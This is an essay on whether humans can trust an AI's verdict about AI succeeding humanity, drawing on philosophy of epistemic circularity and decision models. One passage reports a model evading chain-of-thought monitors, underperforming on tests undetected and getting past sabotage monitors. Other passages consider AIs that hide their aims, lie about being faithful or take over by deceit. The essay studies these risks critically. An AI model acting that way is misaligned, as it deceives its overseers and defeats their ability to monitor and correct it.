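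Dai is unsure how much weight to give the argument that a philosophically competent AI couldn't consistently serve people, and it seems less of a problem for an adviser than for a successor. A civil servant can doubt a government's policy and still brief ministers honestly, partly because she may be wrong and nobody elected her. An AI that is uncertain about morality has a similar reason not to impose its own conclusions. Dai adds that a very capable AI would often have to accept correction from humans who were mistaken about important matters. An adviser could at least tell them so and leave the decision to them. This weakens the argument, though training might still distort the advice.

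### Human-like philosophy and readable reasoning

Joe Carlsmith thinks many people set the standard for AI too high. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he argues that even an AI with very strange motives could be safe, provided it does as people ask when it matters. In a later essay, he rejects the idea that we need AIs we could trust as dictators of the universe, with values that would turn out exactly right however long they reflected. An AI might have a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", and extend it by slightly inhuman "schmilosophy", yet still be honest in the cases that matter.

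Instead, he wants AIs that do "human-like philosophy", the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. He distinguishes the ability to do this from the disposition to do it. A superintelligence would know how humans would extend their ideas about, say, manipulation, but it might extend them differently when deciding what to do. This suggests another difference between the roles, since a simulator might need only the ability and honesty about its findings, while an AI whose word was final would also need the disposition.

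Carlsmith also suggests that people first build AIs that avoid plainly terrible conduct, such as killing humans or lying about their motives, which people can recognise without subtle philosophy. Those AIs could then help with the harder task of building AIs fit for delicate questions, such as how to settle space. This is probably the best argument that the circularity is only partial, because people can agree on most of what the first stage requires without agreeing about the long-run future.

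The exception is again manipulation, which Carlsmith thinks people can't leave until later. He gives reasons why even a well-meaning AI often couldn't just ask humans what they count as manipulation. The case might be too complicated for them to understand, or there might be no time. The AI might also foresee that one way of putting the question would get a yes and another a no. It would then have to choose the wording, and so the answer, before anyone had told it what was acceptable. An AI advising humanity about succession could face this problem in almost every conversation.

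People might detect manipulation more easily if they could follow how an AI reached its advice, and Carlsmith recommends tools for judging an AI's reasoning as well as its conclusions. The most familiar method is reading its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This might reveal that the AI left out an objection because the objection could change people's minds.

That method has recently become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

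These results mostly show what Astra can do when told to hide, and are weaker evidence of what it tends to do. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI found no sign that Astra concealed reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. Long moral reflection presumably needs a lot of reasoning, so these results about hiding may apply less to a reflecting AI than they first appear to.

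Still, it makes the adviser role more demanding. People can check the arguments an AI like Astra gives them as well as before, but they are less likely to learn why it chose those arguments. If a model can underperform without detection, it could also deliberately argue one side of the succession debate weakly, and readers might conclude that the side had no better case.

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) reports that safety experts worry about Astra's use of looped Transformers, a change to the model's internal design. They are less concerned about Astra itself than about the precedent, which other companies could take further, eventually leading to models whose reasoning humans can't read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide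 standard for readable reasoning. Without such a standard, people might have to accept a less capable AI adviser if they want to follow its reasoning.

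## When it is a mistake to let a source vouch for itself

People who can't follow an AI's reasoning might ask the AI whether to trust it. Nobody would judge a used-car dealer's honesty by asking the dealer, and most philosophers agree that something is wrong with this method. They disagree about what is wrong, which matters because some ways of consulting a reflecting AI share the fault and others don't. A circular argument is vicious if it gives people no added reason to believe its conclusion, and benign otherwise.

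### Alston on circular track records

William Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious way is to collect many beliefs that people formed by looking and listening, and count how many were true. Suppose one is your belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Someone has to look to find out whether it is true. Even if a camera recorded the scene, someone would have to look at the photograph. If 97 per cent of the beliefs turn out to be true, we know this only because we trusted perception to check them.

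This argument's premises are about goldfinches and its conclusion is about perception, so the conclusion isn't among the premises. The argument is still circular, because we can't claim to know the premises unless we already take perception to be reliable. Alston calls this epistemic circularity, to distinguish it from the logical circularity of "p, therefore p".

An AI's track record would have the same flaw if only the AI could grade it. Suppose people ask a reflecting AI 1,000 questions about what humanity would conclude after long reflection, and the AI reports that it answered 970 correctly. Even if none of the answers mentions faithfulness, people have no reason to accept the score unless they already think the AI is faithful.

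Alston nevertheless thought that circular arguments could justify their conclusions, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*. On his view, a belief is justified if it comes from a sufficiently reliable source, whether or not the believer knows that the source is reliable. So if perception is in fact reliable, the premises about goldfinches and the conclusion are both justified. But a crystal-ball gazer can likewise argue that if crystal balls are reliable, their record shows it. Someone who wants to know which sources to trust learns nothing from this, and in Alston's words gets "a stone instead of bread". People choosing an AI would be in the same position, because they already know that a faithful AI would rate itself well and want to know whether this AI is faithful.

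### Roxanne and her fuel gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver called Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge reads. The gauge is accurate, but she has no evidence of that and no other way of telling how much fuel she has. She reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. So the tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right this time.
4. The same thing happens on many other days, with various readings, and the gauge is right every time.
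5. So the gauge is reliable.

This is bootstrapping, which means inferring that a source is reliable from a record of its outputs that only the source itself confirms. Roxanne has learned nothing about whether her gauge is reliable. If the needle had been stuck at half, she would have believed every day that the tank was half full, and the gauge would have had the same perfect score. To find out whether it works, she would need an independent check, such as dipping a rod into the tank.

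Roxanne's reasoning looks worthless even though, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody in the story is a sceptic. This suggests that circular arguments have a flaw beyond failing to persuade sceptics.

Vogel meant the example as an objection to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, and so are the gauge and her habit of generalising from many cases, so her conclusion seems to be justified under reliabilism. Briesen (2013), in *Reliabilism, bootstrapping, and epistemic circularity*, notes that a reliabilist can either argue that bootstrapping is not as bad as it looks or deny that the theory permits it, and thinks the denial may be more promising.

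Patrick Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, gives a good reason for the denial. We should ask whether the gauge is reliable, but also whether trusting any source that has a good record by its own account is a reliable method. It isn't, because tea leaves and crystal balls could have equally good records by their own account. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith imagines someone who has an unconscious feel for which sources are reliable and uses circular arguments only for those. Bondy replies that the person would deserve the credit, not the argument, just as the hockey player Wayne Gretzky would deserve the credit for playing well with a bad stick.

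Bondy's objection depends on many sources being unreliable. If nearly every AI were faithful, few people would go wrong by believing an AI's account of its own record. But they would already have a good reason to trust the AI before they looked at the record, so the record would add nothing.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the trouble extends well beyond reliabilism, to any theory that says a source can give you knowledge even if you don't know that it is reliable. Such a theory allows people to collect facts from a source and then use those facts to show that the source is reliable. Cohen calls this the problem of easy knowledge, because it shouldn't be that easy to learn that a source is reliable.

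Even the principle may not be strict enough, because it lets people learn that a source is reliable at the same time as they learn other things from it. Suppose an AI writes a thousand pages of moral philosophy, including a chapter on why it is faithful, and everything fits together. Readers might come to trust the chapter and the rest of the book at the same moment. They would not have relied on the AI before believing it faithful, but they would have done no more checking than Roxanne. To rule this out, people would have to know that a source is reliable before they could learn other things from it. This is hard to do with our own senses, but an AI is an outside source that people can check in other ways.

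### Barnett on knights, knaves and fools

In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, David Barnett (2013) compares Roxanne with Raymond, who is visiting an island of knights, knaves and fools. Knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond asks an islander, "Are you a knight?" The islander says yes, and Raymond believes him. This is self-verification, which means believing that a source is reliable because it says so. Roxanne doesn't do this, since her gauge shows only the fuel level.

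Barnett thinks Roxanne and Raymond went wrong by trusting a questionable source at all, and that trusting it about itself is only a special case of this mistake. On this view, Raymond had no reason to think the islander was a knight, so he would have been just as wrong to believe him about the weather. Roxanne was already wrong on the first day, when she believed that the tank was full.

In the main argument, Barnett supposes that Roxanne had good reason to believe the first reading. She could then hardly deny that the gauge was correct that day, because this follows from the reading and what she believes about the tank. The same reasoning applies to each of the first ten days. If the gauge has five possible readings and gives them at random, the chance of ten correct readings in a row is about one in ten million. So if she had good reason to think that all ten were correct, it would be absurd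 for her to doubt the gauge. But she plainly hasn't shown that the gauge is reliable, so she can't have had good reason to believe its readings.

Some philosophers would still let her believe the first reading, because they think people may trust a source by default, as most of us trust a stranger who gives us directions. That dispute matters less for AI, because few people would say that default trust should cover a decision as large as succession.

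Barnett qualifies this claim by noting that boasts are often less credible than other testimony. Suppose the island has only knights and fools, in equal numbers. A fool who is wrong about his neighbour may be calling a knight a fool or a fool a knight, but a fool who is wrong about himself is always calling himself a knight. Barnett calculates that you should be three-quarters confident when an islander says that his neighbour is a knight, but only two-thirds confident when he says that he is one himself. The islander's claim about himself still gives Raymond slightly more reason to trust him. If knaves are as common as knights, however, it gives Raymond no more reason to trust him, because knaves also claim to be knights.

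### Three tests for a vicious circle

Michael Bergmann holds that letting a source vouch for itself is a mistake when you already doubt the source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of colour vision. If you think your colour vision is faulty, or have considered the question and suspended judgement, you can no longer rely on your beliefs about colours, so you can't use them to restore your trust in your colour vision. Without such a doubt, circular reasoning may be harmless. His view explains why it is useless to ask a suspected liar whether he is lying, but it doesn't easily explain what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning, because she has never doubted her gauge and just doesn't know whether it is reliable.

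In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Michael Titelbaum looks instead at whether the inquiry could have gone against the source. He objects to what he calls no-lose investigations, in which someone starts without good reason to believe a claim. She knows that she won't end up with good reason to reject it, and that if it is true, she will end up with good reason to believe it. Titelbaum thinks no correct theory of justification allows this, except in a few odd cases, such as those involving memory loss.

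His example is a king who has heard a rumour that the jester Giacomo is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo, on pain of death, to describe his conquests. If the rumour is true, Giacomo will tell true stories, and if it is false, he will invent convincing ones. That evening he tells many stories of broken hearts, all of them true. The king has still learned nothing, since he would have heard equally convincing stories if the rumour were false.

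Titelbaum's test depends on what the inquirer knows beforehand. Someone who drills for oil directly above a large deposit is certain to find it, but drilling is still a fair test because she doesn't know the deposit is there. In the same way, a fair examination of an AI is still worthwhile even if the AI is so faithful that it was bound to pass.

Jonathan Weisberg's diagnosis, which he calls No Feedback, is roughly that people can't use conclusions they drew from some evidence to support something that the evidence didn't support by itself. Roxanne's evidence is a list of gauge readings, such as full, a quarter and half, which doesn't show whether the gauge is accurate. She uses the list to form beliefs about the tank, then compares those beliefs with the same list and finds a perfect match.

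Barnett observes that, on the most natural reading of this diagnosis, Roxanne may believe that her gauge has made no errors so far, and goes wrong only when she infers that it is reliable. He finds that hard to accept, because ten correct readings would be excellent evidence of reliability if she really knew they were correct. Weisberg does allow that her reasoning might fail earlier.

People can bootstrap even from a source they rightly trust, as a case Barnett adapts from Weisberg shows. Charles knows that his barometer is reliable but not whether it is perfect. For a hundred days he treats each reading as certain, then concludes from the resulting flawless record that the barometer is perfect. Bergmann's question about doubt doesn't obviously identify his mistake, because he doesn't doubt that the barometer is reliable. Barnett answers that Charles should be only as confident in each reading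 as he has reason to expect the barometer to be accurate. People would make the same mistake if they took an AI that outside tests had shown to be right 95 per cent of the time, asked it more questions, marked every answer correct, and concluded that it was always right.

The tests also give different results for Raymond. If he doesn't know in advance what the islander will say, his question passes Titelbaum's test, because a fool might say no. But if he has suspended judgement about the islander, Bergmann's test still rules out relying on the answer. A coin toss can also come out either way, but it gives no evidence about AI succession, so it would be a mistake to rely on a source just because it passes one of the tests.

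### Rules that defend themselves

Philosophers disagree about whether it is a mistake to use a rule of reasoning to defend that same rule, and Barnett leaves the question open. One such rule is that if p is true, and p implies q, we may infer q. Someone would be using this rule to defend it if they argued that when its premises are true its conclusion must be true, that the premises are true in this case, and that the conclusion is therefore true.

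The argument for using a rule of reasoning to justify itself is that people can follow a rule without taking anyone's word or first believing that the rule is reliable. With the most basic rules, they may also have nothing else to reason with. A rule can fail by its own standard, so it may count for something when one passes. For example, "Believe only what an experiment has confirmed" has a problem because no experiment has confirmed it.

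But some terrible rules pass too. A gambler might follow the rule that whatever has failed so far will work next time. When a friend tells him that this rule has always failed, he can reply that it will therefore work next time.

An AI could defend its moral reasoning in the same way. Carlsmith's imagined AI, which extends human concepts by a slightly inhuman "schmilosophy", might find on reflection that schmilosophy is an excellent method. The AI would then be using a rule to justify that same rule, and philosophers could argue about whether this gave the rule any support. But for people who don't reason by schmilosophy, the AI is an outside source, and they would have only its word that its method was good. They would be in Raymond's position, so the more lenient view of rules wouldn't help them.

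### What the tests imply for a reflecting AI

People could ask an AI whether it is faithful or whether AI should succeed humanity, or they could ask it for an argument about succession and check that argument line by line. The table gives a judgement on each and the premise that decides it.

| Request to the AI | Bergmann's test: existing doubt | Titelbaum's test: a possible result against the source | Weisberg's test: no feedback |
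|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you faithful?" | Vicious, because people who seriously ask have not made up their minds. | Vicious if people know beforehand that the AI will say yes. | A single answer involves no feedback. A long record that the AI marks itself is vicious. |
| "Should AI succeed us?" | The doubt undermines the verdict until independent evidence removes it. | Not vicious if the AI might give either answer. | Vicious if people use the verdict as a reason to trust the AI. |
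| An argument that people check | Benign if people can judge each line without the AI's word. | Vicious if people know beforehand that the argument will pass. | Benign unless people take the AI's word that nothing is missing. |

### Asking the AI whether it is faithful

This circle is vicious in nearly every realistic case. Bergmann's test allows it for someone who has never wondered whether the AI is faithful, but that person would have no reason to ask. People who have raised the question and suspended judgement can't rely on the AI's answer to settle it.

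On Titelbaum's test, much depends on how the AI came to give its answer. If a company has trained its AI to tell customers it is faithful, everyone knows what it will say. If that answer were a good reason to trust the AI, people could, like the king with his jester, get that reason just by asking.

Suppose instead that nobody has trained the AI to answer in a particular way, and that it might well say no. A yes would then be weak evidence that the AI is faithful, provided that most unfaithful AIs are confused, like the fools on the island, and so sometimes admit that they are unfaithful. But people worry most about an AI that is hiding its aims, and such an AI would say yes. Unlike a knave, who is wrong about everything, it only has to lie about this.

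If an AI were asked whether it is faithful, "no" would be a more useful answer than "yes". On Barnett's island, knights and knaves both claim to be knights, so an islander who denies being one must be a fool. Similarly, an AI that denied being faithful would be either unfaithful or wrong about itself. People could conclude this without trusting the AI, and either possibility would be a good reason not to act on its verdict.

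A longer interview might also help. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* agrees that it is dogmatic to believe a witness is reliable solely because he says so, but argues that people can learn something from a rich body of testimony if they examine it critically. A witness who talks for three days may contradict himself, and if he doesn't, that may count slightly in his favour. People could question an AI about its values in the same way and look for answers that conflict. The evidence would come from their own comparison of the answers, and the AI could fail that test. Still, a capable AI with a hidden aim might find it easy to stay consistent, in which case consistent answers would show very little.

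### Asking the AI whether AI should succeed humanity

A verdict on succession needn't be circular, because the question is about the future and the AI might answer it without mentioning its own reliability. If people have independent evidence that the AI is faithful, they can use the verdict as they would any expert's opinion. If they don't, they shouldn't rely on it under either Bergmann's test or Barnett's principle, though Barnett's principle would apply equally to the AI's answer on any other subject. This supports premise 2 of the circularity argument, that people need some reason to think the AI is faithful. It also suggests that when an untested AI gives only a verdict, that verdict is unsupported rather than circular.

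Premise 3 makes the argument circular again if people can judge faithfulness only by relying on the AI's account of what they value. They would then be using one part of the AI's testimony to support another, and the tests would give much the same result as they do for Roxanne's gauge.

Part of the verdict may also concern the AI itself. Suppose it says AI should succeed humanity because humans would, on reflection, accept digital minds as their heirs, and because its own values are good enough for it to govern. If outside tests have shown that the AI reports human opinion accurately, people have some reason to accept the first claim. But those tests may be little evidence that it judges its own values well, since a source can be reliable about most things and less reliable about itself, as people often are when they rate their own abilities. So relying on the AI for the second claim could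 be viciously circular even if the first was well supported.

People could also reason in a circle themselves. After the AI says yes, they might conclude that AIs have good values and that, because the adviser is an AI, its advice deserves more trust than they first gave it. Weisberg's principle forbids this, because they reached the claim about good values only by accepting the advice. Titelbaum's test doesn't rule it out if the AI might have said no.

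### Checking the AI's argument line by line

People who can judge every line of the AI's argument for themselves, as a mathematician checks a proof, don't need to trust the AI, so there is no vicious circle. On Bergmann's test, whether the circle is vicious depends on whether their doubt about the AI extends to the premises. Suppose line 14 is the claim that a certain kind of digital mind feels joy, and the checkers accept it because the AI has studied such minds and they haven't. Then they have good reason to believe line 14, and everything that follows from it, only if they have good reason to trust the AI.

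Weisberg's principle applies to objections the argument might leave out. After approving every line, the checkers may also conclude that the argument omits no serious objection. If they believe this because the AI told them so, they can't use that conclusion to show that the AI argues fairly.

Titelbaum's test raises a less familiar worry, which is that line-by-line checking may have little chance of going against the AI, even though the checkers are looking for mistakes. Suppose the AI is so skilled that it could argue either side without the checkers finding anything wrong, and they know this. If they ask for the case for succession, they can be sure it will pass. They are then in the king's position, however carefully they read, because the argument would have passed even if its conclusion were false.

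People checking an AI's argument could test whether they are able to catch its mistakes by asking it for two proofs, one that AI should succeed humanity and one that it shouldn't. At least one of them must contain a false premise or a bad step. If the checkers find no fault in either, they know their checking is too weak to settle the question. If they find a real mistake in one, the other may still be wrong, but they have learned that they can catch a mistake in this AI's arguments.

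## The same circle in human reflection without AI

People who check an AI's argument rely on their own judgment, and they can assess that judgment only by using it. If humanity reflected for a thousand years without any AI, it would still be using human judgment to decide whether human judgment had improved. So someone who wants AI to do the reflecting can reply that all reflection is circular in this way, and that it is unfair to hold this against AI alone.

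### Yudkowsky on questioning your mind with your mind

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts part of this reply in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). He asks why he expects the sun to rise tomorrow. It always has, but that is a reason only if the future will resemble the past, and his evidence for that is that it used to. His reasons eventually become circular. He doesn't expect anyone to find a way out soon, because an argument can persuade only a listener who already has some way of reasoning.

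Yudkowsky refuses to place any assumption beyond question, but he doesn't conclude that people may believe what they like. He keeps examining his assumptions with the best mind he has. He has specific reasons to doubt his brain, since it evolved for life on the savanna and not for mathematics. But natural selection would have eliminated brains that were hopeless at learning from experience, so he can explain how his own might have come to work.

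He contrasts this with a sheet of paper with two sentences on it. One says that everything on the sheet is true, and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The first sentence affirms everything on the sheet, including itself, but nothing explains how the writing could have come to match real helium atoms.

We can ask for the same kind of explanation for an AI. If it learned from human writing, that explains fairly well how it could know what people think about promises or theft, but much less well how it could know what people would think about digital minds after a thousand years of debate, because nobody has written that down.

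Yudkowsky also points out that if he trusted a computer program instead of his brain, the decision to trust it would still be his own. So people who delegate their reflection still use their own judgment to choose the AI, and then have fewer chances to use it again.

He illustrates the problem of trusting a source because of its own claims with someone who believes the Bible is the word of God because the Bible says so. Any reason to doubt the book is also a reason to doubt its claim to be reliable. But he adds that the book's claim about its origin would deserve to be taken seriously if the book had contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry and had never been wrong about anything. An AI could in principle earn similar consideration through a record that people had checked.

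### Wright on trust without evidence

The philosopher Crispin Wright offers a more formal defence of unsupported trust in his half of Wright and Davies's *On Epistemic Entitlement* (2004). He imagines counting the books on a shelf in his office and getting 26. He has relied on his eyes and memory, and on books not appearing or disappearing while he counted. He could have his eyesight tested, but then he would have to trust his eyes when he read the report. Every check depends on something unchecked, so Wright thinks people can have an entitlement, a right to trust something without evidence for it.

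Wright sets conditions on which assumptions people may trust in this way. People must have no sufficient reason to think the assumption false. Any attempt to justify it must also depend on further assumptions that are no more secure, and so on without end. The inquiry must be worth attempting too, which it is if failing would leave people no worse off than not trying and succeeding would leave them better off. Wright also suggests an exception for assumptions that people already have some specific reason to doubt.

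Our basic powers of reasoning seem to qualify, but an AI's faithfulness probably doesn't. People have specific reasons to doubt that faithfulness, such as the possibility that training rewarded the AI for pleasing its makers. They can also test part of it using much safer assumptions, since comparing the AI's forecasts with real votes requires little more than counting.

A very long reflection produces no votes to count, so every available check on it may be as doubtful as the AI. But people would still have specific doubts, and a failed succession could be far worse than never attempting one.

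In Wright's example, Robinson Crusoe is starving on an island where the only food is an unfamiliar fruit. He has no reason to think it is edible, but he should eat it, because at worst it will do him no more harm than starvation. Humanity would be in his position only if refusing succession were at least as bad as the worst possible succession.

Even then, Crusoe has a reason to eat the fruit but no reason to believe it is edible. Wright observes that if you are undecided about whether your eyes work, seeing snow doesn't make it rational to believe it is snowing. Similarly, people who merely gamble on an AI's faithfulness might act on its verdict, but the verdict shouldn't convince them.

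Some philosophers doubt that entitlement supports belief even in the human case. Pedersen (2009), in *Entitlement, value and rationality*, asks whether entitlement is a warrant for belief at all, since it doesn't seem to rest on reasons that bear on truth. *On Epistemic Alchemy* argues that Wright's proposal makes it too easy to turn a mere right to trust something into a justified belief in it. Wright replied to several of his critics in *On Epistemic Entitlement II* (2014). The second objection looks particularly serious for AI, because people could start with no evidence about a system and end up with what they took to be knowledge about the best future for the universe.

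### Is an AI in the same position as our own judgment?

People already doubt whether an AI is faithful, and those doubts make it a mistake to let the AI vouch for itself. But they also doubt human moral judgment. The fear of making mistakes like Aristotle's was the main reason for reflecting. So doubt alone can't justify treating AI and human judgment differently.

A better reason is that people can do without any particular AI's judgment, but not without human judgment. Someone who distrusts an AI can think for herself, ask other people or consult a different system. If she distrusted all human judgment, including her own, she would have no judgment left to rely on and couldn't even conclude that an AI would do better.

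Human judgment counts for more in ethics than in arithmetic because ethics offers few ways to check an answer, though this doesn't show that humans are more reliable than AI. Most people are worse than a calculator at long division, and they are right to rely on one because they can check its answer by multiplying back.

There may also be a deeper difference for questions about what humans value. One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, who doesn't believe in objective moral truths, says that their true values would be the ones they reached by reflecting in a way they endorsed. On this view, human reflection partly makes the answer correct. An AI might predict that answer accurately, but its prediction couldn't make the answer correct.

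Another commenter objects that a method you endorse can miss something crucial, and that you may not be able to tell useful information from manipulation. In the commenter's example, someone asks you to find the prime factors of a huge number, 2,048 binary digits long, by whatever method you like. You find 2 and 7, search for another century without success, and decide that what remains must be prime. Then you learn of another factor, and it checks out. Finally, a hypnotist convinces you that the answer is 2 × 2, and you thank him for the information.

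The first commenter replies that a number has the same prime factors whatever method people use to find them, whereas on this view of values, reflection has no further fact to match. The reply seems right, but the commenter also admits not yet knowing which process of reflection to endorse. Choosing one would partly be an attempt at self-discovery, and people could get it wrong.

So human reflection may have a special authority over what humans value, provided nobody has manipulated it. It has no such authority over whether a digital mind is conscious, because people can't make a machine feel joy by concluding that it does. Human reflection could therefore help determine whether humans would accept an AI successor's values, but not whether the successor has a life worth living.

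### Human flaws and the origins of human values

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai lists many reasons to distrust human reflection. Dai says people have no workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, don't realise how bad they are, and want power and status more than they admit. Plausible philosophy can also lead them badly astray. Dai's examples include Ayn Rand's Objectivism and the Marxist doctrine of dialectical materialism.

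Dai cites the cryptocurrency exchange FTX as a case of philosophical overconfidence, but one commenter thinks it was a case of fraud and bad incentives. The commenter also defends society's low regard for philosophers, arguing that a culture that gave its highest status to theorising might get little else done.

Even if Dai is right about every flaw, the list isn't a reason to prefer AI. Dai concludes that humans can't safely build powerful AIs, oversee them or serve as the model for their values. People who fall for bad philosophy written by other people will presumably also fall for it when an AI writes it. Dai hopes instead that humans will keep correcting themselves, as they seem to have done over very long periods, if nothing gains the power to stop them.

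Ord, who joined the discussion, is more optimistic for much the same reason. He expects humanity to succeed if it has enough time and avoids the traps, because it has made moral progress for three thousand years, often when very few people were free to think about such things. Dai worries that people would fall into a trap early on, or end the process too soon out of overconfidence. Another participant doubts that there has been much progress at all, arguing that machines have made it easier to do without slaves, cameras have made it more rewarding to look kind, and the way people treat animals shows how little has changed underneath. If so, a longer reflection might improve only people's outward behavior.

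Dale and Saad examine a different threat, which comes from the origin of human values. They ask us to imagine someone who believes baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that she was given a pill designed to make her believe it. Her belief may still be true, but she no longer has good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply this reasoning to ethics. Natural selection favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

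Dale and Saad say that these arguments are extremely controversial. The narrower ones are more plausible than those that try to debunk all of morality, but even a narrow one could disrupt a decision about succession. If it undermined our belief that humans matter more than other beings, we would no longer know how humans compare morally with AIs. A human assembly might vote against digital successors because of a bias that suited prehistoric bands, and agreement among its members would not reveal the mistake.

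The view that reflection makes our values correct offers only partial protection. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief if she knew how it had evolved. Dale and Saad point out that even if reflection makes her values correct, the evolutionary facts count against her current belief. But they would be a reason to reflect further, not to stop treating her reflection as authoritative.

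An AI trained on human writing would inherit many of the same biases. It might also question the values its makers gave it, because it would know that imperfectly rational people chose them. Debunking arguments should therefore make us less confident in human reflection without making us more confident in an AI's. They would be a reason to prefer the AI's reflection only if we had some reason to think its values came from a better source.

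### Letting possible reflections judge one another

The result of a reflection may depend on accidents such as whether people read Western or Eastern philosophy first. One proposal is to consider many ways humanity's reflection could go, and let the people in each judge whether the others are legitimate. A reflection rejected by people in most of the others would lose influence. The judging would then repeat, with the judgments from each reflection weighted by its new influence, until the weights stopped changing. If a misaligned AI seized power in one reflection, people in the others would presumably reject its conclusions, so that reflection would lose its influence.

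The judging may be able to settle on any of several outcomes. Imagine a list of ten possible reflections. People end up secular in six and religious in three, and in the last an AI takes over by deceit. Each kind approves only of its own kind, and a reflection stays on the list only if more than half of those still on it approve. Only the six secular ones survive the first round, and after that the list no longer changes. If six had been religious and three secular, the religious ones would have won. A list containing only the takeover would also be stable.

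Somebody therefore has to decide which possible reflections go on the list and how many of each, which is already a question about human values. Somebody also has to predict how each reflection would turn out. If an AI makes the predictions, people need to know that they are faithful, which is the original problem of circular trust.

Several stable results would be harmless if they agreed about succession. One commenter on Dai's essay suggests that good reflection should reject slavery and keep people out of cults, but that it may not matter exactly how libertarian people become. But if the secular reflections favoured succession and the religious ones opposed it, humanity would have no single conclusion to reach. A faithful AI would have to report the split. Humans reflecting by themselves would follow only one of the paths and might never learn about the others.

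### Does handing over need only to beat the alternative?

People may have to decide on a handover before anyone can show that human or AI reflection deserves their trust. In the June 2026 Forethought guest essay, Bentham's Bulldog argues that a handover only has to be better than the alternative, not perfect. Without one, humans might deny rights to immense numbers of digital minds. Human values would also change over time unless somebody locked them in, which would be like the ancient Egyptians forcing theirs on every later society. If the distant future will have values that seem alien to us either way, Bentham's Bulldog would rather they came from careful moral thought than from whatever spreads most efficiently.

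The essay compares three possible futures. In an optimal world, people or AIs use resources according to the right values. In a compromise world, they follow a bargain among reasonable moral views, and in an unguided world, like ours, they follow no moral plan. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world would have less than a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than a tenth of the value of a compromise world. A handover done correctly would probably lead to one of the two better worlds, while continued human control would probably lead to the unguided one.

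These guesses can make a risky handover look attractive. If an unguided world is worth 1, a compromise world 10 and a failed handover nothing, succession comes out ahead once its chance of success passes 10 per cent. But a successor could also fill space with suffering. If failure meant an outcome like that, worth minus 100, the chance of success would have to be about 92 per cent.

The comparative argument therefore lowers the standard of trust, sometimes by a lot. People no longer have to know that an AI is faithful, but they still need some evidence of how likely it is to do better than humans and how badly it might fail. The AI's own estimate doesn't help unless they already trust the AI.

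Bentham's Bulldog proposes a deal that would reduce what humans stand to lose. Humans would keep the solar system and a large share of resources, and AIs would decide what to do with the rest of the cosmos. This is appealing because few people intend to use distant galaxies. But a successor that had hidden its aims might not honour the deal, and that is the case in which people would most need protection.

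### Keeping the option open

The comparison between succession and permanent human control leaves out the option of keeping power now and handing it over later. Bentham's Bulldog says the essay is mainly about whether to hand over power, not when. But people who accept its whole argument might still do better to wait, because a delay is easier to end than a succession is to reverse.

An invented example shows how much this could be worth. Suppose a proposed successor has a 70 per cent chance of being good. A good successor is worth 10, and human rule is worth 1. If people wait, they will find out for certain whether the successor is good, and hand over only if it is. Waiting is then worth 7.3 on average, unless a disaster in the meantime leaves a future worth nothing. The last column of the table gives the chance of such a disaster at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

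| If a bad successor is worth | Handing over now is worth | Waiting without a disaster is worth | Waiting is better if the chance of disaster is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the same as human rule | 7.3 | 7.3 | 0 per cent |
| 0 | 7 | 7.3 | about 4 per cent |
| minus 10 | 4 | 7.3 | about 45 per cent |

The first row is close to Crusoe's situation. If the worst successor would be no worse than human rule, people gain nothing by waiting and should hand over control now. As the possible harm grows, it becomes worth accepting a considerable risk to find out more.

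People also have to learn something about the successor while they wait. Otherwise they would face the same choice later and would have run the risk of delay for nothing. Developing better tests of faithfulness might easily justify a pause, but asking the same AI the same question would not.

Humanity would lose little from the passage of time alone. Ord calculates that it could wait for millions of years, at most, before it began to lose an appreciable fraction of the future. The main risk is what might happen during the delay, such as a war, a rival's reckless AI or a harmful institution that humans make permanent.

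Dale and Saad rely on a similar contrast between acting and waiting when they propose a parliament of varied AIs that would act only if most or all of its members agreed. It would often do nothing, which they accept because people could correct most mistakes of inaction later. They acknowledge that this reasoning fails in combat or on a motorway, where a pause can be fatal. An arms race between AI developers might be another exception, if one side's restraint let a less careful rival choose the successor.

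People must also still hold the power they mean to keep. If companies and governments hand one decision after another to profit-seeking AIs while everyone else waits, people may lose the option to refuse succession without anyone having chosen to give it up. Bentham's Bulldog thinks some kind of handover is probably inevitable in the long run. If one is already under way and nobody can stop it, the comparative argument is much stronger, and it may be sensible to replace a careless handover with a more careful one. If humans can still stop it, they should wait if a bad successor would be far worse than human rule and they have a realistic way to find out which kind they would get.

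## What an AI's verdict on succession can show: a probability model

People who only partly trust an AI can still learn something from its verdict, and a simple probability model shows how much. The model's numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

### A thousand imagined cases

Let F be the claim that the reflecting AI is faithful, and S the claim that the successor would be good. Before asking the AI anything, people give F a probability of 0.6 and S a probability of 0.5. The model treats F and S as independent, which would be wrong if representing human values faithfully made an AI more likely to be a good successor.

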